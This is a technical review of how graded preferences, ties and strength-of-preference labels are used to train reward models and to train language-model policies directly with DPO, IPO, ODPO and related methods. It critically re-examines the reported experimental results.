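The median grade minimizes the average absolute error, so it is the best prediction, whereas soft labels lead to the mean. The coding also assumes equal steps between grades. The scale has no grade for a tie, so 3 and 4 are the two "slightly better" grades, and the penalty for naming the wrong winner of a close pair is C₂. The penalty is the same for writing "better" for a "slightly better" pair, and twice as large for writing "much better". The penalty on grades can therefore be lower for picking the wrong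 response than for exaggerating the lead of the right one. The helpfulness scores only partly correct this, because close responses often have equal scores.

Other generative judges record only a winner. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), a judgement's outcome score is 1 if its verdict matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A second score rates the written reasoning, with a low enough weight that a correct verdict always ranks above an incorrect one. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pairwise prompt to get a written critique and then a verdict on which response is better, without a grade.

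A developer can still get a number from a one-word verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of the probability that the model writes "A". If that probability is 0.88 and the probability of "B" is 0.12, the logarithms differ by 2, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 2. But a model that has just written a paragraph in favour of A may be almost certain to write "A" next, even if the comparison was close. The probability also depends more on how easy a difference is to see than on how large it is, as is true of human judges' choices.

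*IRPM* (2026) samples several critiques and scores for each response and compares each score with those of the other response. The preference probability is an average over these comparisons, so it accounts for variation in the model's scores from one critique to the next.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, covers three more formats. The first uses the average log-probability of answering "YES" when asked whether a response is good. The second scores each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, defaulting to 5 if three attempts produce no readable score. The third ranks four responses and gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so adjacent responses differ by one point regardless of how much better one is than the other.

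## What experiments show about graded labels

Nearly all the experiments below start with graded comparisons and test, roughly, whether a reward model trained on the grades works better than one trained on the winners alone. The results can help a developer who already has grades decide whether to use them, but they give less evidence about whether grades are worth collecting. Most of the experiments measure only pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward.

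### Plain, margin and scaled losses on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs in three separate runs, using the plain loss, a loss with a margin equal to the grade, and the scaled loss, which uses the grade as a weight. They repeated all three runs starting with a model they had first trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of single responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average of four category scores.

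| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Rating model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
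| Rating model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The margin loss scored 4 points higher than the plain loss on safety and 3 points lower on reasoning, so the two ended level overall. It did slightly better than the plain loss when training started from the rating model. The scaled loss was ahead by 1.2 points from one starting model and 1.0 from the other. With this many test questions, each overall score has a standard error of about 0.6, before counting any variation between training runs. The scaled loss probably helps a little, but we can't tell how much from one score per loss.

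The rise to 93.7 came more from the ratings than from the grades. The rating model scored 93.0 before it was trained on any comparisons, which is higher than the scaled loss reached without it. Starting from this model, neither the plain nor the margin loss improved the score.

The three losses gave even closer results when Wang and colleagues used them in DPO to train a chatbot directly. The resulting models scored between 40.4 and 41.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues nevertheless adopted the scaled loss for the HelpSteer3 reward models, citing the RewardBench result.

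### What has replaced RewardBench

RewardBench is no longer a good test of small improvements. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 94.1 in October 2024, leaving little room for higher scores. Some of its remaining errors were disagreements with GPT-4, whose judgements are used as the correct answers in parts of the Chat-Hard category. A rival model beat theirs by at most 2.2 points on the parts labelled by people, but by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4.

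Researchers now use several newer benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, the direct successor to RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses two others, PPE and RMB, and reports a second average that excludes RewardBench because of "known data contamination issues".

In that paper, the effect of the extra labels depends on whether the benchmark average includes RewardBench. The researchers trained reward models of four sizes, with and without labels that marked single responses as good, normal or bad. With RewardBench included, the labels lowered the average score of three models by 0.1 to 0.3 points and raised the fourth by 0.7. Without it, they raised all four by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The effect is close to null in both cases, and the labels grade individual responses rather than comparisons.

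*Command A* (2025), a report on an enterprise language model, describes a reward model trained on soft labels, some of which came from the strength of people's preferences, with 0.5 for ties. The model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RMB, a newer and harder benchmark. These scores reflect the whole training process, including about 4 million pairs that other reward models had relabelled, so they don't isolate the effect of the grades.

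### Three, five or unlimited levels

Liu and colleagues compared labels with different numbers of levels, but a model supplied the labels. For each of about 80,000 pairs in a public dataset, a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset estimated the probability that the first response was better. From each probability they drew a binary label, a three-level label (0, 0.5 or 1) and a five-level label (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1), so that each kind of label equalled the probability on average. They then trained two small models on each kind of label and on the exact probabilities, with five runs each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

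| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, changing the number of levels makes no more difference than the usual variation between runs. On RewardBench, three levels scored more than 3 points higher than two, and going from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. If human grades behaved like these, a simple scale with a tie would give most of the benefit.

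There are good reasons to doubt that the gains from finer labels would carry over to human labels. The researchers created the noise in the binary labels by drawing them at random from the large model's probabilities. The lowest cross-entropy any small model reached was 0.570, about what a small model would get if it matched the large model perfectly and the large model were 74% sure of every pair. If the small models came close to matching the large one, at least a quarter of the binary labels contradicted the response to which the large model gave the higher probability. Finer labels removed some of this artificial noise. People's choices may be less noisy, and their grades may be biased.

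Models trained on the large model's exact probabilities were also learning from the top-ranked model on RewardBench at the time. The gain from using five levels instead of two also depended on the loss. It was 4.3 points on RewardBench with the logistic loss, but only 0.8 with the hinge loss.

### Replacing decisive labels with ties

Liu and colleagues then kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. A lower cross-entropy in the table means that a model's probabilities are closer to the teacher's.

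| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, cross-entropy | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that including some ties in the training data improves learning. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench rose in some cases and fell in others, and both models did worse there when half the training pairs were ties than when none were. When every training pair was a tie, the models learned to give all responses the same reward, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

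The effect on cross-entropy is far clearer. Models trained without ties were much too confident, and replacing a quarter of the labels with ties cut Gemma's cross-entropy by 91%. Ties apparently kept the reward gaps from growing too wide, which barely shows in the accuracy figures.

The experiment replaced decisive pairs with ties, whereas a developer usually has to decide whether to keep the ties or drop them. At 75% ties, the models were trained on only 8,192 decisive pairs but did about as well on RewardBench. The ties may have made up for the missing pairs, or 8,192 pairs may have been enough. Training a model on those pairs alone would have shown which explanation was right.

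### Learned cut points against older losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on human grades from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. For each of the 12 combinations of model, training set and benchmark, they compared three ordinal losses with learned cut points against the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The averages below come from the overall scores in their tables.

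| Loss | Average over 12 settings | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, symmetric cut points | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Likelihood, asymmetric cut points | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

Of the three ordinal losses that Afsharrad and colleagues tested, only the symmetric likelihood matched or exceeded the baselines on average, and it lost in 5 of the 12 settings. The other two scored lower on average than the scaled and margin losses. These results don't support the paper's statement that its ordinal methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines", and they show that learned cut points don't guarantee an improvement over numbers chosen by hand.

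The 12 settings also amount to fewer than 12 independent tests, because each trained model appears on both benchmarks. One of the six models trained with the symmetric likelihood, Llama on HelpSteer2, accounts for more than half of the average lead over the scaled loss. The lead over the margin loss is spread more evenly across the models. The main tables include no plain Bradley-Terry model, so they compare ways of using grades but do not show whether grades help.

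### Noisy grades and noisy runs

Every run used the same random seed, which hides how much the results would vary by chance. The paper's label-noise tests give some idea. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with the symmetric likelihood after corrupting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the grades. In one test they moved a grade one step up or down, and in the other they replaced it with a random grade. RewardBench averages were:

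| Corrupted grades | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Corrupting all the grades by one step gave a better score than corrupting three quarters of them, with the score on reasoning tasks rising from 72.6% to 88.1%. The extra noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of several points can evidently arise by chance. Most of the leads within single settings are smaller than that.

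Each one-step change was equally likely to go up or down, so the errors would mostly cancel even if the learned cut points did not absorb them. Afsharrad and colleagues call the changes "systematic" and suggest that the cut points do absorb them, but an annotator who always exaggerates would be a better test of systematic error. The changes also never reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. RewardBench accuracy stayed the same when nearly every grade was wrong by one step, which suggests that it depends mainly on the direction of the labels.

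Random replacement often reverses a preference, and accuracy fell steadily. The tests used only the symmetric likelihood, so it is unknown whether a plain Bradley-Terry model would have lost more accuracy.

### Smaller errors or a smaller unit?

Afsharrad and colleagues report one comparison with plain Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench, Llama trained on HelpSteer2 ranked 433 pairs wrongly with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric ordinal likelihood, a fall of 35%. In the pairs it ranked wrongly, the plain model scored the worse response higher by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. They conclude that the ordinal model's mistakes are much less severe.

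The two models' error margins are on different scales. Multiplying all the plain model's rewards by 0.13 would reduce its average error margin to 0.50, the ordinal model's average, without correcting any rankings. As explained in the paper, the penalty on the cut points keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's. The largest error is about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal model. Each is about five times that model's average, as one would expect if the two sets of errors had similarly shaped distributions and differed mainly in scale.

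A fair comparison would divide each model's error margins by the typical size of its gaps over all pairs. Alternatively, one could fit a single multiplier for each model on separate data, so that its probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible, and then compare the probabilities.

The number of errors doesn't depend on the unit, so the fall from 433 to 282 is better evidence that grades help. But it comes from one pair of runs, in the setting where the symmetric likelihood had its largest lead over the older losses. The count of 282 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the same kind of model scored 94.1%, 72.8%, 89.7% and 80.4% in the four categories. Given the number of tasks in each category, those scores imply at least about 400 errors. The lower count may come from a different checkpoint.

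### Predicting the grade

Predicting the grades of new pairs is a more direct test of whether a model has learned the strength of preferences. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric likelihood model predicted 29.7% of grades exactly and 72.5% within one step. On the HelpSteer2 training data it reached 60.2% and 95.7%, so it had memorized a good deal. The paper also reports higher figures of about 55% and 85%, but these are for a HelpSteer3 validation set that the researchers also used to choose which checkpoint to keep.

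Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut points to reward models they had already trained with the older losses. They conclude that this can't recover what models learn through joint training. The last row below is a simple benchmark calculated from the distribution of grades in HelpSteer2.

| Method | Exact | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric likelihood, trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% |
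| Margin, cut points fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, cut points fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled, cut points fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always predicting 0 | about 22% | about 55% |

The jointly trained model beats the constant guess, though by only 8 points on exact grades. All three of the other models do worse than the constant guess, which points to a problem with the fitting method. The researchers adjusted the cut points but kept each model's gaps at their original size. If a model's gaps are too wide on new pairs, it will predict too many extreme grades wherever the cut points are. A better method would also fit a multiplier b for the gaps:

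P(grade k or higher) = σ(b d − cₖ).

With b near zero, the model's predictions would barely depend on the rewards, and it could predict the most common grade instead. Without this multiplier, the comparison doesn't show that joint training is necessary.

### Why accuracy can't measure gap sizes

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two rewards is higher. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 5, and a reward model gives them 0, 4 and 5. Its pairwise accuracy is perfect, although it scores the middle response almost as high as the best one. This error matters when rewards are averaged. A chatbot that always gives the middle response has a true average of 1, while one that gives the best and the worst equally often has a true average of 2.5. The reward model's averages for them are 4 and 2.5, so it ranks the worse chatbot first.

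In simulated control tasks, Kaufmann and colleagues found that ResponseRank improved the policies more clearly than it improved accuracy, which differed only slightly from Bradley-Terry's. They suggest that ResponseRank's rewards had a more useful shape, which accuracy does not measure.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) measured the learned gaps directly. Their labels record which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. The training loss then uses the model's current gap between C and D as the margin for A over B. They applied this method to DPO on UltraFeedback, where AI evaluators had scored every response, so they could compare the learned gaps with the differences between those scores.

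The experiment compared two ways of choosing which preferences to pair, with six runs each. In the first, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of two. Models trained this way had the best accuracy on held-out pairs, about 8 points above the nearest existing method. The second chose preferences at random, so strong ones appeared more often as the stronger of two. These models were less accurate, but their gaps had the highest correlation with the score differences, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have picked them.

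Spearman's correlation measures whether the predicted differences are in the right order, and Pearson's measures whether they are proportional to the true differences, apart from an added constant. The two versions had similar Spearman correlations but very different Pearson correlations. So the more accurate model could be used to identify the larger of two differences, but not how much larger it was. The true differences came from AI scores, which may also have uneven steps.

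With human data, nobody knows the true score differences, but developers have other options:

- They can show new judges two pairs and ask which has the larger difference, then check whether the reward gaps agree. This tests the order of the gaps without giving any grade a number.
- They can predict grades on new pairs, with cut points and a multiplier fitted on separate data, and compare the result with a constant guess.
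- They can collect many choices for the same pairs and compare the shares with the predicted probabilities. This tests how well the gaps predict agreement, so an obvious spelling mistake would still count as a large difference.

### Annotation cost

None of these experiments compares grades with binary labels at equal annotation cost. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of labels, all from a model. Wang and colleagues compared losses on grades they had already collected, from three to five annotators for most pairs. Their best reward model also used the helpfulness ratings, which are extra annotations.

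The ordered logit gives a rough idea of what a grade should be worth. With the seven-grade cut points used earlier (±0.3, ±1 and ±2), the Fisher information in one graded answer, compared with one binary answer, is:

| True gap | Binary answers needed to match one graded answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 |

For two equally good responses, grading is worthwhile if it takes less than 30% longer than choosing. Annotators probably spend most of their time reading the responses, so a quick grade could easily stay under that limit. When one response is much better than the other, grading could take far longer and still be worthwhile. These figures assume that all annotators use the same cut points and that the noise has the same spread for every pair. They also cover only how precisely the gap between one pair of responses is estimated. A developer could spend the time saved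 on new prompts, which may improve a reward model more than a better estimate for an old prompt.

Asking which of two preferences is stronger may cost more, because a judge has to read up to four responses. Chittepu and colleagues also used twice as many of these judgements as there were pairs in the dataset. Their more accurate version keeps a judgement only if a chosen preference turns out to be the stronger one, so a developer would pay for some judgements and then discard them.

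An equal-cost experiment would randomly assign annotators either to choose the better item in each pair or to grade how much better it is. Both groups would be paid for the same number of hours and label as many pairs as they could. The developer would then train several models on each group's labels and test how well they predict which item other people prefer, and by how much, in new judgements. Training another model on the graders' choices without the grades would separate the value of the grades from the effect of having fewer pairs.

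## From graded comparisons to a trained policy

Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the size of a reward gap, but the language model trained on those rewards does. Seen as a policy, a language model gives each response y to a prompt a probability π(y). Developers usually train the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β is the weight of the penalty.

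### How a gap changes the odds

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z.

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every response to a prompt. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B therefore removes it:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp(d/β).

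A gap of ln 3 triples the odds of A against B when β = 1 and multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, when β = 0.1. Doubling the gap squares the factor in either case.

Raising β corrects reward gaps that are all too wide by the same factor, but no value of β corrects gaps that are wrong relative to each other. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, a reward gap of 0.1 raises the probability of the higher-reward response to 73%, and a gap of 0.5 raises it to 99.3%. A reward model that overrates spelling corrections will therefore change the policy a lot for a trivial benefit.

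In the exact solution, a mistaken gap on one prompt doesn't affect the policy's answers to other prompts. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to fix spelling can limit how well it learns to fix medicine doses.

### Training the policy directly

DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express each reward in terms of the policy. Z cancels again, leaving

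d = β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)].

The gap d now measures how far training has shifted the policy from B towards A. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and the trained policy gives them 0.03 and 0.02. The odds of A over B have tripled, from 1:2 to 3:2, so d = β ln 3, which is 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 0.1.

DPO puts this d into the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(d). Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with strength β σ(−d). Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the factor σ(−d) could cause the language model to degenerate. With the factor included, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

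Any reward-model loss that depends only on d can be used in the same way, including those with margins, weights and soft labels.

### Soft labels and IPO

If every judge prefers A, the best gap under a binary label is infinite, so training keeps making B less likely relative to A, however large β is. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) addresses this problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the argument by IPO's developers that DPO overfits nearly unanimous preferences and ends up ignoring the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports their explanation that DPO removes the regularization a separately trained reward model provides.

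Soft labels are one remedy. From a formula that Chen and colleagues give for the ideal policy, a soft label p multiplies the reference policy's odds by

[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

This is finite for any label below 1. (Their next formula, for the target gap, has an extra factor of β. The target is ln(p/(1 − p)), as it is for a reward model.)

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. With d defined as in DPO and A as the preferred response, the loss is

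(d/β − 1/(2β))²,

which is smallest when d = ½. The target comes from a different aim, which is to maximize the average probability that a response beats one from a fixed policy, minus the same penalty. In the version that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, the opponent is the reference policy.

To see where the ½ comes from, suppose A and B are the only responses, the opponent gives each half the time, and a share p of judges prefers A. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, A wins with probability ½(½ + p) and B with probability ½(½ + 1 − p), a difference of p − ½. The squared loss gives the same difference because a share p of the labels has a target of ½ and the rest have a target of −½. The table shows the two methods' targets and the resulting change in the odds at β = 0.1.

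| Share preferring A | DPO gap | DPO odds multiplied by | IPO gap | IPO odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 59,049 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 6 trillion | 0.45 | 90 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 148 |

The DPO columns also apply to soft labels of 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.

IPO keeps the policy near the reference, but it doesn't use grades. When each pair has one label, every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same target strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true gap and weakens it on pairs with a large one.

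The fixed target can also leave the worse response more likely than the better one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO moves the policy's log-odds a constant distance from the reference policy's. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to give the worse response, a perfect fit at β = 0.1 divides that ratio by 148, leaving the worse response nearly seven times as likely. Such ratios are common for long responses, whose probabilities are products over many tokens. IPO also controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward* notes, so both can become much less likely.

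IPO's loss is the Gaussian GBT loss for outcomes of ½ and −½. A developer who has graded comparisons could therefore replace ½ with a number that depends on the grade.

### An offset that grows with the difference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add strength of preference to DPO by subtracting an offset Δ from the gap. Their method, ODPO, uses

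loss = −ln σ(d − Δ), with Δ = α f(δ),

where δ is the difference between two quality scores, f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset. This is the margin loss with DPO's gap in it, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

The paper describes the offset as a lead that the preferred response must reach. In the experiments, however, f was the logarithm and α was usually 1, which gives

loss = ln(1 + δ exp(−d)).

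The logarithm is negative whenever δ is below 1, so many pairs had a negative offset. In the first experiment, the scores ran from 0 to 2, so the offset was at most 0.69, and it was −4.6 for a difference of 0.01. At d = 0, the push on the gap is δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.67 for a difference of 2 and 0.01 for a difference of 0.01. For small differences, ODPO therefore works almost like weighting each pair by δ. Much of its success may come from ignoring pairs that barely differ.

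That experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the scores. Amini and colleagues trained models with many values of β and looked for the best trade-offs, meaning runs that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the reference policy. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500. In a similar experiment on toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, ODPO's share of the best trade-offs in the toxicity experiment fell to 57%. Both experiments used classifier scores, so the offsets had none of the noise of human grades.

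The third experiment used summaries of Reddit posts that people had scored on a seven-point scale. A one-point difference gave an offset of 0 and a six-point difference gave 1.79. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above half.

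Larger values of α produced higher rewards but moved the policy further from the reference, much as a smaller β would. Using δ as the offset instead of its logarithm also moved the policy further from the reference. Models that reached a reward of about 0.8 had a divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm and about 1 without it.

### Direct training with ties

Chen and colleagues put DPO's gap into the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, producing DPO-RK and DPO-D. For a pair labelled as a tie, the push on d is

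Rao-Kupper: σ(α − d) − σ(α + d)

Davidson, with ν = 1: σ(−d/2) − ½.

α is again Rao and Kupper's threshold. Both expressions are zero at d = 0 and negative when d is positive, so training moves the policy back towards the reference policy's odds. The table compares them, at θ = 3 and ν = 1, with a soft label of 0.5 and with ordinary DPO with the tie counted as a win for A.

| Treatment of a tie | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
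|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | −0.37 | −0.85 | −0.99 |
| Davidson | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.45 |
| Soft label 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Win for A | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The researchers tested the methods on translation from Chinese and French into English, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and ordinary DPO treated the higher-scoring one as the winner. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each post as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

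Adding ties to ordinary DPO's training data and treating them as wins lowered output quality in all three tasks but kept the policy closer to the reference. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same data, reached about the same best quality as ordinary DPO without ties and stayed closer to the reference policy. Each experiment used a single random seed, and none of the ties came from people.

The effect on the gaps was much larger. At β = 0.1, the gaps on new Chinese-English pairs were (mean ± standard deviation):

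| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A gap of 13 at β = 0.1 means training has changed the odds between two nearly equal translations by a factor of exp(130), or about 10⁵⁶. DPO without ties had made the policy strongly prefer one of them without good reason. Under the Rao-Kupper model, its gaps correctly identified only 33% of tied pairs, compared with 72% for DPO-RK, but 87% of clear pairs, compared with 75%.

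Even treating ties as wins reduced the spread of the gaps. The main experiments did not test a soft label of 0.5 for ties, so they do not show whether a tie model is better than this simpler method.

### Choosing ties to remove a bad habit

People often prefer longer answers, so a policy may learn to write at length even when length adds nothing. A feature like length is spuriously correlated with the labels in the training data, meaning it predicts them without making a response better, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the correlation.

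Labelling a response and an equally good padded copy of it as a tie teaches the policy that padding has no value. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study which ties to add when a developer can train on only some of them. They count each response in a tie as winning half the time, which is equivalent to a soft label of 0.5. The push on a gap m is then −½ tanh(m/2), so a tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent.

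The researchers first analyse a model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of known features. They measure its reliance on spurious features as the mean squared contribution of those features to the gaps, before multiplying by β. The predicted effect of a tie on this reliance is the strength of the push, tanh(m/2), multiplied by a factor that measures whether the push is in a useful direction, after allowing for how the rest of the model will readjust. Some ties push in the wrong direction and increase the reliance.

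Calculating the direction takes a lot of compute and requires knowing which features are spurious. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the spurious differences between tied responses follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2), where m is the policy's gap between the two responses. This benefit grows with the size of the gap, whatever its sign. A developer can therefore train on the original preferences, compute the policy's gap on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. The proof covers only small additions of ties, because each added tie changes the value of the others.

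In simulations with known features, 100 ties chosen this way did as well as about 300 random ones. The researchers also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with quality during training. In the other, safe responses usually contained more emojis. Both correlations were reversed in the tests.

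| Task, with 500 added ties | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In these tasks, replacing the irrelevant details or deleting the emojis easily created true ties. With human labels, choosing the largest gaps could be risky. A policy may have a large gap on a pair labelled as a tie because it relies on a spurious feature, or because it has correctly learned that one response is better. If an untrained judge calls the two medicine doses a tie but the policy correctly favours one, this method would be especially likely to select that pair. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

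### When a model can't make every improvement

A policy with limited capacity may have to give a worse answer to one prompt to give a better answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that binary labels can't settle such trade-offs. Suppose a developer has only two models to choose between for training, and they differ on two prompts. The numbers show how much each of two possible customers values the better response to each prompt.

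| Prompt | Model with the better response | Value to a clinic | Value to a recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine dose | Model 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Cover letter | Model 2 | 1 | 3 |

The clinic should choose Model 1, which leads by 9, and the firm should choose Model 2, which leads by 2. But both customers prefer the same dose answer and the same cover letter, so their binary labels are identical. An algorithm given only those labels must choose the same model for both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

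This argument proves their theorem that no algorithm using only binary choices can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The theorem holds for any amount of data. It applies to RLHF and DPO, and also to ODPO if its scores come from binary choices.

The theorem requires a conflict. If one available model gave both the right dose and the better letter, binary labels would be enough to find it. As evidence that conflicts occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start. However, a loss can also rise because the model generalizes badly or the label is wrong, so this result doesn't rule out a model that improves on all the examples.

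The theorem also covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. A binary question can also compare across prompts, such as whether the better dose matters more than the better letter, and the answer would distinguish the clinic from the firm. Chittepu and colleagues use labels of this kind.

Whitfill and Slocum show that the missing information is the relative size of reward gaps on different prompts. Under standard axioms, a preference over models corresponds to an average reward, and two reward functions represent the same preference if they differ only by one common multiplier and a constant for each prompt. A gap of 2 on one prompt must therefore count twice as much as a gap of 1 on another.

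### Asking what an improvement is worth

They propose asking labelers for their willingness to pay, the largest amount they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then minimizes (d − w)², where w is that amount. CDPO, their version for training the policy directly, applies the same squared loss to DPO's gap, so it resembles IPO with a target of w in place of ½. They prove that, with enough data, training a reward model on these amounts and maximizing the average reward selects the most preferred model. The proof assumes that the value of an improvement is linear in money.

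Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. If that is right, the extra time is well below the 30% more time that a seven-grade answer would be worth, even for two equally good responses.

CDPO predicted the amounts on new pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CDPO is trained to minimize that error. If DPO's gaps had the same spread as the amounts but no relation to them, predicting 0 for every pair would roughly halve DPO's error.

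In the most direct test, labelers priced the responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The algorithms had to choose a mixture of the two models, a setting in which DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts and CDPO favours the one with the higher total price. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. In those, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, counting both as right when the labeler was indifferent. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

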